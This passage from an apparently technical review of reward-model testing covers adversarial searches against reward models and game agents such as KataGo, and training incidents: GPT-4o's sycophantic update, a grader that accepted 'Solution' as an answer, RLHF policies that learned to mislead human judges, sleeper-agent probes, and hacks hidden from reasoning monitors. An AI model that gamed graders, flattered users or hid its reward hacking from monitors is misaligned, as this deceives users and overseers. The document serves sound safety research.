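Adv-RM can find a failure only if its second reward model recognizes that the answer is bad. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0, and compare two bad answers to the same prompt:

| | Target's score | Second model's score | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models overrate it | 2 | 2 | −18 |
| Only the target overrates it | 0.5 | −2 | 20.5 |

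The attacker learns to write the second answer, while an ordinary policy trained on the target would learn to write the first. The search therefore avoids shared errors, even when they earn the highest scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors even in ensembles. Models that differ only in the order of their training data, like the pair in the gold-model experiment, are especially likely to have them.

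Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It also means that when an attack stops working after two rounds, there may only be no large disagreements left to find. The second model can also err in the other direction and give a good answer a low score. People did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models. If pairs like these enter the training data, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to answers that were no worse.

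In mathematics, relying on disagreement between reward models worked much less well than using an answer key. Juneja and colleagues adapted Adv-RM to step grading with two process reward models. When guiding Gemma-3-27B, a larger solver, on the OlympiadBench problems, the Adv-RM grader led to 61.0% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for the grader trained in their own game. They built both systems and had to change Adv-RM's training data, so the original method might have done better.

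In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one policy to exploit a frozen reward model and a detector to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal representations. During later training, the detector reduces the reward for suspicious answers. A policy trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, and detectors trained in one domain helped in others, so an attack may reveal something about failures in other domains.

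A detector can still miss kinds of exploitation absent from its training examples. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so finding the errors that reward models share on them may require people to label the highest-scoring answers, an expense that Adv-RM was designed to avoid.

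## Adversarial opponents in games and control tasks

Researchers have also compared random testing with optimized search on trained agents, such as simulated robots and Go programs. These agents are policies, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about reward models. They are relevant because researchers ran both kinds of test on the same learned system. The simulator or the rules of the game also determine whether the agent failed, so the results don't depend on a gold model or a human judge.

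### Searching for rare crashes and falls

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents on two tasks. In one, the agent drives a simulated car and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, it keeps a simulated humanoid standing and fails if the humanoid falls. Each episode begins with a random track shape in the driving task or random joint positions in the humanoid task.

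The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. If an agent fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ random episodes is $(1-p)^N$. A developer who ran 10,000 episodes would therefore have a 91% chance of seeing no falls. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer would need about $3/p$ episodes, or 330,000 here, which is more than the agent's entire training took.

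To search faster, the researchers trained a neural network to predict failure from the starting situation. The finished agent failed too rarely to supply examples, so they used records from its training, when weaker versions failed more often. They then drew many random starts, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table shows the expected number of episodes before the first failure, as the median and range over five agents.

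| Choice of starting situations | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Those that caused failures in training | no failures found | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Highest predicted risk | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, the random search would take 77 hours. The guided one took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Weaker agents can guide the search if the same situations are difficult for every version. The predictor may greatly overestimate how often the finished agent fails, but the search still works if it ranks the starting situations correctly. If the finished agent fails in entirely new ways, the method doesn't work. The check that Luo and colleagues ran before training their robots has a similar limit.

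Retesting agents on their failures from training was less reliable. One of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle every start that had made it fall during training, but it still fell from others.

A guided search picks difficult starts, so its raw failure rate is too high. Uesato and colleagues corrected this by weighting each result. If $P(x)$ is the normal probability of a start and $Q(x)$ its probability in the guided test, the estimated failure rate is

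$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

where $c_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure from a start that the test chose 100 times as often as normal thus counts as a hundredth of a failure. To estimate the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, the guided method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing 510,000.

The researchers also used both methods to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The version they chose with the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one they chose with random testing.

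### Opponents that win without playing well

In a game, the search can control an opponent instead of the starting situation. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had learned to compete by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. They froze each victim and used PPO to train a new opponent rewarded only for winning. The opponent could observe the victim's actions but not its internals, and it trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victim.

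In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the trained adversary won 86% without standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper also never stood up. In sumo wrestling, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against the other two victims.

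Opponents that moved randomly or not at all served as a control. They won less than 1% of the time in the running and sumo games, so testing with them would have missed most of the victims' weaknesses. In the shootout, they won as often as 30% to 50% of the time. A goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, which may explain why even one that didn't move did so well.

To find out how the adversary won, the researchers hid its position from the runner, so the runner saw a blocker in a normal starting pose instead. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary, although it did worse against the normal blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw, without needing to block it physically.

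The adversary caused the most unusual activity in the victims' neural networks, but random opponents caused activity that was almost as unusual and still rarely won. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the adversary's success. Noise can take a learned system far from its training data without exposing its failures.

### The attack on KataGo

The robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from limited skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

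The researchers trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, which it could query but not inspect. The adversary started with random play and trained first against an early version of KataGo, then against stronger versions with more search. The first adversary used less than 1% of KataGo's training compute. It learned to make KataGo pass too early when KataGo played without search, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. A hand-written rule against such passes stopped this attack completely.

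The researchers then trained a second adversary against the version with the rule. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, surrounded the ring and captured it. This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, although the second figure comes from only 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, including a novice on the research team. A Go expert on the team learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server. People had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without exploiting this weakness.

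Random play would not have revealed KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack. None of the simple opponents tested, including one that chose random legal moves, did well once KataGo used at least four visits. Without search, a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to random moves, while the latest version did much better. A developer who tested only with random moves would have seen a large improvement between the two versions, but the cyclic attack worked against both.

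KataGo also has a learned estimate of who will win from a given position, which is close to a reward model. In games it lost to the cyclic attack, this estimate typically put KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until just before the capture. KataGo uses the estimate to choose its moves, so it can choose moves that lead to overrated positions, in the same way that best-of-n selection picks overrated answers.

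More search helped because it let KataGo look further ahead. In ten positions from games it lost, KataGo had chosen a bad move with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight of them. However, an adversary trained against more search set its traps further in advance. In five positions from games KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

### Defences against known and new attacks

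Training against an attack usually stops that attack. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against its adversary, and the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%. But a new adversary beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original, this time by tripping it. A runner trained only against the adversary also lost its ability to play normal opponents.

KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. A later network trained this way won all 50 test games against the original adversary, even with only 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

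*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

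| Defence | Win rate of earlier attacks | New attack | Win rate of new attack | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions | 0% | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Training on cyclic positions | 0% | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | Final attacker of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | Separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
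| Vision transformer | 2.5% | Retrained cyclic attack | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other new attacks all used rings, and a human player would find the differences between them minor. The defenders had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general danger.

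The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks. The separately trained attacker, which won 81% of games at 512 visits, won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, and that attack methods requiring less compute would help to build that collection.

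Each defended program would have scored nearly perfectly on a test made from known attacks. The same could happen with a reward model retrained on the failures an earlier policy found, which is a reason to collect new failures after each round of retraining.

### Results from 2026

Both groups had suggested training against a varied population of opponents, hoping it would include strategies that an agent never meets when it plays only against itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two such methods, league training and PSRO. Policies trained this way were generally harder to exploit than a policy trained without a learning opponent. But when each policy was frozen and a new opponent was trained against it with PPO, the opponent eventually won more than half its games.

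Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, compared random and learned removal of some of a player's legal moves in small poker games. The player continued to learn under the restrictions. In the largest game, the player lost 0.63 units per hand when moves disappeared at random and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose them. In standard Leduc poker, a much smaller version of the same game, Kujur also restricted the same number of situations in both conditions, and the player lost 1.03 with random removal and 2.32 with learned removal. The trained attacker had almost no advantage in a game about collecting resources, where the player's result fell by 0.10 with random removal and 0.13 with learned removal. Many situations in that game are about equally important, so an attacker has less to gain from choosing among them.

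*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) compares ways of changing a scene to make a robot control program fail. The programs already performed well on the original scenes of 12 simulated tasks. A change counted as successful if it made the program fail at least two of three trials.

| Source of the scene changes | Successful changes |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 18.8% |
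| Adversary that sees the program's code and its attempts | 56.0% |
| Adversary that sees only the attempts | 26.4% |
| Eurekaverse, an earlier feedback-guided method | 0.0% |

Much of the adversary's advantage came from reading the code. Eurekaverse did worse than random changes at this stage, so guidance does not guarantee a better test. Random changes also exposed a fair number of failures here, unlike the random opponents in sumo or Go.

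### Rewarding defeat and rewarding a high score

In a zero-sum game, an opponent is rewarded for making the victim fail, whereas a policy trained on a reward model is rewarded only for a high score. The 97.3% win rate against KataGo therefore doesn't estimate how often training against a reward model would go wrong. Like a successful attack on a reward model, it shows only that the attacked system has a serious weakness.

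The Go adversary received the same reward whether it won by becoming a better player than KataGo or by finding a trick, and the trick was probably much easier to learn. A policy trained on a reward model likewise tends to learn whichever route to a high score is easier.

The searches also differ in how far they move from ordinary behaviour. The Go adversary started from random play, and no KL penalty kept it close to normal games. Language models usually start from a competent policy and often train with such a penalty, so they may never reach failures as strange as the ones the adversary found. Uesato and colleagues searched only among starting situations that also occur in random testing, which makes their search more like language model training. The failures they found were rare but possible in normal use, and reinforcement learning can make such failures common.

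Outside games with a winner and a loser, rewarding an opponent for the victim's failure can produce useless tests. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example in which the opponent has an action that guarantees the victim a bad result, whatever the victim does. The opponent learns to take that action, which reveals no weakness that the victim could fix. A search for failures in a robot's reward model could go wrong in the same way if it could cover the camera. The reward model would make mistakes, but no reward model could do better from those images. A policy could exploit the mistakes only if the robot could cover the camera itself.

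## Reports from real language-model training

The failures of the Go programs and simulated robots happened in experiments designed to find them. A company that trains a chatbot usually combines several reward signals, changes many things at once and learns of some failures only from its users. A few companies and research groups have published accounts of training that went wrong after the reward signal passed its checks. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

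### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning on a weighted set of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

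Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An example with invented numbers shows how the combination can still fail. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets the higher total once user feedback has more than a third of the weight. A static test of either signal alone would give the same result at every weight.

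Before the release, OpenAI ran fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, along with safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. Experts also tried the model by hand, and a small share of users received it in a trial. Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response in the trial.

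None of the release tests measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The user trial could not fill the gap because it tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. It therefore partly measured the same feedback that the updated model had learned to increase, much as a gold model can share its proxies' biases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

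Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. It committed to giving more weight to hands-on testing, which was the only original check that had given any warning.

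The account contains no measurements, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI does not report training the same model without the new signal, so it is unclear how much of the change came from user feedback.

### A grader that accepted "Solution" as an answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a training run that collapsed. The grader, a general language model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a question, the correct answer and the policy's reply, and had to decide whether the reply matched the answer. The replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL distance from the initial policy rose sharply. The policy had learned to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader consistently accepted.

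The grader here was given the correct answer and still accepted a reply that contained no answer. Process reward models have also rewarded near-empty answers, but they had no answer key.

The researchers then built a static test from this discovery. On five sets of questions, they gave a range of graders ten near-empty replies, including a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in several languages. The table compares the results with accuracy on VerifyBench, a human-annotated test for graders that are given a reference answer.

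| Grader | VerifyBench accuracy | Near-empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge | 80.2% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
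| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |

The first three graders are within 1.4 points of each other on VerifyBench, but one of them accepted about eleven times as many near-empty replies as another. Qwen2.5-72B also agreed well with people on 500 ordinary replies. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. Those replies were a small language model's attempts to answer the questions, so few of them probably resembled the collapsed policy's replies.

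The average is misleading here as well. General-Verifier accepted few of the replies overall, but it wrongly accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of questions from the AIME mathematics competition. A policy has to find only one such reply during training, and could then use it for every question.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the larger graders, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, accepted more near-empty replies than those with 7 and 14 billion, which combined low error rates with good agreement. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggests this may be because larger models more often solve the question themselves instead of judging the reply. A grader that does this may answer "yes" when its own solution matches the reference, without checking the reply.

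An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter grader's average error on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of open-ended reasoning problems, where graders often need the question to judge the answer, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's overall error from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

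Adding near-empty replies to the training data worked better. The researchers started with an existing set of 160,000 graded replies and had a language model write solutions to 20,000 of the questions. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, labelled it wrong, and added it to the set. None of these sentences matched any of the ten test replies. All three graders below use the same base model.

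| Training of the 7-billion-parameter grader | Near-empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training as a grader | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| 160,000 graded replies | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary grading data, even though the vulnerable 72-billion-parameter model had labeled it. The added sentences removed most of the remaining failures and barely reduced agreement. These sentences are perturbed failures, made by cutting solutions short, and the researchers learned from the collapsed run which perturbation to make.

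A low error rate on ten known replies does not rule out errors on other replies. A search for phrases similar to the known ones found "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted for 16.1% of the grade-school questions. Zhao and colleagues also suggest studying phrases from the end of a solution, such as ones that announce a final check.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Anyone who reads the output of a policy that writes only "Solution" can see the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied failures that people overlook. They trained language models on two tasks using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and paid people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

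In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. One reward model learned from human judgements of such arguments, and another from general chat preferences. In the programming task, the policy earned the reward when its program passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated the human judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The false approval rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

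| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies hardly became more accurate. On the reading task they learned to argue consistently for wrong answers and to invent convincing evidence. The trained programming policy wrote wrong programs that passed all the tests the judges came up with, and its code was harder to read. Policies trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

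In a static comparison, the programming reward's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of human judges, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two judges. But the reward and the judges both relied on a few simple tests, and training exploited this shared blind spot.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the training code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500, and that in 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. They also report that the reward models did not receive the story during training. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge only how persuasive an argument sounded.

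Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chat preferences. They gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer policy and made smaller changes, such as letting the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the score, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer policy, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the score rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not improve, but it does not fully explain the original decline, though Chandna and colleagues attribute the decline entirely to the cuts.

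They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy, for which they found milder problems, such as about a third of the prompts being cut off. The rise in false approvals was still measured in those policies, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where a developer would try to give the reward model enough information to judge an answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval can teach a model to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

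### Planted failures and natural ones

Researchers often plant a failure to test whether a detector can find it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues checked whether a detector that finds planted failures also finds those that arise in training. They used a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. An earlier probe had reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appears in its instructions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues added a more flexible classifier and tried many settings. Their best version worked well on the sleeper agent but was not much better than chance at spotting wrong programs from their own trained policy.

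One possible reason is that the sleeper agent's internal activity differs when the trigger is present, and a probe can detect that difference. A policy that has learned to write programs that pass easy tests may have no comparable signal when a program is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their result comes from one type of probe.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared planted and natural errors more directly. It tested CriticGPT, a language model that OpenAI researchers trained to review code written by ChatGPT, on two kinds of bug. Contractors inserted some bugs into working answers and could use an existing critic to check that each was hard to find. The other bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a human rater had already noticed.

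The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. Contractors preferred model-written reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time for natural ones. People had already caught every bug in the natural set, which favours human reviewers, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the critic was worse at finding natural bugs.

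The ranking of critics also depended on the type of bug. The version of CriticGPT trained only with reinforcement learning clearly beat ChatGPT on inserted bugs. Its reviews of code with natural bugs contained fewer false alarms than ChatGPT's but could be less complete. The production version of ChatGPT had much more training than CriticGPT, which did better on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount.

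Inserted bugs were still useful for training. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, probably because contractors agreed less about a review's quality when they had not been told where the bug was. McAleese and colleagues warn that inserted bugs differ considerably from natural ones and suggest training models to insert more realistic mistakes. ChatGPT had been trained with human feedback, so optimization may have encouraged some of its natural bugs, but the study does not separate those from ordinary errors.

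CriticGPT also exposed a problem with human labels. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless. Reviewers found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of the answers it criticized. Without the critic's help, a second person gave such a low rating to only 6% of answers that the first had rated flawless. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the critic had selected the first group of answers. Still, a test set labelled by unaided people may count some failures as successes and credit a reward model for approving them.

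Planted failures remain a common way to test detection methods. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit biases in reward models while hiding this goal, so that others could practise finding the goal. The probe result is a reason to test such methods on failures from ordinary training too.

### Which failures become public

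These reports show that ordinary training on a plausible reward signal produced the failure, which a deliberate attack cannot show. In the GPT-4o case, the failure also reached a very large number of users before the developer withdrew the model.

These reports cannot show how often static tests are wrong. Nobody has a reason to publish an account of a training run in which the static tests were right, so failures are overrepresented. Among the failures, conspicuous ones are more likely to become public. Very short replies revealed the collapsed run, and OpenAI saw within two days that its update was misbehaving. Wrong answers that convince people may go unreported because nobody notices them.

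Training can also hide a failure from the people monitoring the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which pressure on the model's written reasoning cut its use of terms related to reward hacking by 61%. In the same run, the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

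OpenAI described the tests and reward signals used for its GPT-4o update but not the test scores or the signals' weights, so outsiders cannot check whether a different static test would have predicted the increase in sycophancy. Identifying the cause would take further training runs that each leave out one signal, which are expensive for a large model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements during the GPT-4o update might have shown whether user feedback was making the model more sycophantic.

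## How to build a test set that anticipates the optimizer

A developer can collect many optimizer-found failures before the real training run, because weaker optimization that takes less compute also produces them. The procedure below starts with the initial policy's ordinary outputs, moves to outputs selected or trained for high scores, and ends with a test under conditions the developer has not used before. The last column divides an illustrative budget of 1,000 labels among the steps.

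| Step | Catches | Misses | Cost besides labels | Label needed | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label initial outputs by score band | High-scoring mistakes the policy already makes | Mistakes that first appear in training | One round of sampling and scoring | Success or class of failure | 300 |
| Compare mean scores of the classes | Failures that weak optimization will make more common | Classes nobody has named, rare very high scores | None | The same labels | 0 |
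| Label best-of-n winners | Overrated answers to each prompt | Behaviour the initial policy never shows | n scored outputs per prompt | Success or class of failure | 200 |
| Label pilot checkpoints | Behaviour that training creates | Failures that appear later or with other seeds | Two short training runs | Success or class of failure | 200 |
| Search for failures | Severe errors the other steps did not reach | Whether training would reach them | About one training run | Success or failure | 60 |
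| Perturb good outputs | The return of a known fault | Failures nobody has thought of | Very little | Known from the change, with spot checks | 40 |
| Run the final test | Overfitting to the earlier examples | Conditions unlike those held out | Two full training runs | Careful, independent judgement | 200 |

### Fix the optimizer and the prompts

Before collecting any test data, the developer writes down the training algorithm, the strength of the KL penalty or the value of n in best-of-n sampling, the number of training steps, and the rule for combining step scores. These settings determine how rare a failure can be and still matter, since best-of-256 can multiply a failure's rate far more than best-of-4 can.

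The test set should also include the training prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much they improved a policy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with that improvement, while accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted it much better.

The source of the test answers also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen, Lou and colleagues had found that the source made little difference, but their reward models differed only in label noise, which probably lowers accuracy on every source alike. A developer can't assume in advance that a reward model's accuracy will be similar across sources, so it is safer to test it on answers sampled from the policy.

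### Label initial outputs by score band

Scoring an output usually costs much less than labelling it, so for text the developer can score 10,000 initial outputs, divide them into low, middle and high score bands, and label 100 from each. In the earlier worked example, where 1% of outputs are wrong answers that score 0.9, the labellers would see about 100 of those answers. Labelling 300 random outputs would find about three, with a 5% chance of finding none. For a physical robot, every attempt is expensive, so it makes more sense to label them all.

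When a class of failure does not appear at all, the *rule of three* limits how common it can be. Setting the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent outputs, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% gives an upper bound on its true rate $p$:

$$p \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no failures in 300 random outputs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts provide less evidence than 300 answers to different prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to share mistakes. The bound applies only to the initial policy, because optimization can make a rare failure common.

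Next, the developer compares each class's mean score with the mean score of the outputs it competes with, as Luo and colleagues did for robots. For text, these are the other answers to the same prompt. If the developer labelled equal numbers of outputs from each band, they must weight each label by the number of outputs it represents. In the example, a label from the low band represents 79 outputs and a label from the high band represents one.

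A few examples of a class may be enough to estimate its mean score. If scores within the class have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of ten examples has a standard error of 0.06, small compared with the gap of 0.29 that made wrong-drawer failures grow. To catch classes that nobody named in advance, labellers can describe each high-scoring failure in their own words before assigning it to a class.

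### Reweight the initial outputs

The labelled initial outputs can also give a rough forecast of the optimized policy's failure rate. The developer gives each output the weight $w_i = e^{r_i/\beta}$ from the formula for the optimized policy and calculates the weighted share of failures. This needs no new labels, but a few high-scoring outputs may supply most of the weight. The *effective sample size* measures how many equally weighted outputs would be about as informative:

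$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the worked example, 1,000 random initial outputs are worth about 102 at $1/\beta = 10$ and about 19 at $1/\beta = 20$.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions, accurate reweighting takes roughly $e^{K}$ samples, where $K$ is the KL distance. That is about 25 samples at 3.2 nats, 22,000 at 10 nats and 485 million at 20 nats. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives a second requirement, that the sample size grow with the chi-squared distance, which in the example is 53 at 3.2 nats. Reweighting is therefore practical for mild optimization but not for a policy that has moved far from its starting point.

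The effective sample size doesn't show when a sample is missing a whole class of outputs. With 100 outputs from the example, there is a 37% chance that none is a high-scoring failure. At $1/\beta = 20$, the effective sample size would then be about 20, and the forecast success rate would be almost 100%, although the true rate is 27%. The rule of three is a useful check because finding no such failures in 100 outputs is still consistent with a rate of up to 3%.

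### Label the winners of best-of-n

The developer draws 64 answers to each of 100 prompts, then labels the highest-scoring answer among the first 16 and the highest-scoring among all 64. This takes at most 200 labels. In the worked example, about 15 of the answers picked from 16 and about 47 of those picked from 64 would be high-scoring failures.

Labelling winners takes far fewer labels than labelling random initial outputs. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that best-of-64 selects a high-scoring failure at most 5% of the time. If they label random initial outputs, they need about 3,700 labels with no such failure among them. If they label winners, they need only 60 with no such failure, because $3/60$ is 5%, although they still have to generate and score 3,840 answers.

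Checking the top-scoring answer to each question also exposes failures that can be missed when scores are pooled across questions and grouped into bands. For example, a confident bluff on a hard question may score in the middle band overall but still beat every honest attempt at that question.

Some evidence suggests that examples from the top of the quality range are also the most useful for improving a reward. Zhang and colleagues used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. They refined each rubric by having another language model identify what distinguished two answers. On medical questions, the policy trained with the original rubrics had a 21.7% win rate against a stronger model. Refining the rubrics on one pair of answers from a fairly weak model raised the win rate to 22.4%, while one pair from a stronger model raised it to 26.5%. Four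 varied pairs from strong models raised it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

### Run pilots and label several checkpoints

Best-of-n cannot find behaviour that the initial policy never shows, so the next step is to train the policy against the reward model. Two short runs with different seeds require 200 labels if 25 random outputs are labelled at each of four checkpoints per run. A failure that makes up 5% of outputs at a checkpoint in both runs has a 92% chance of appearing at least once among the 50 outputs labelled at that checkpoint. The outputs should include answers to prompts outside the training set.

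Twenty-five labels are enough to notice a new kind of failure but not to measure its rate precisely, since the standard error can be as high as ten percentage points. More precise monitoring needs an answer key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used one to check all 25,600 answers that a small policy wrote during training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, which is good evidence that the policy was not exploiting the reward.

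That run lasted only 100 steps, and problems can start later. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics improved on both the rubric score and a gold score until about step 240. The gold score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. A 200-step pilot would have shown only improvement. The ranking of two rewards can also reverse after the peak, as it did for the story judges that Raychev and colleagues compared.

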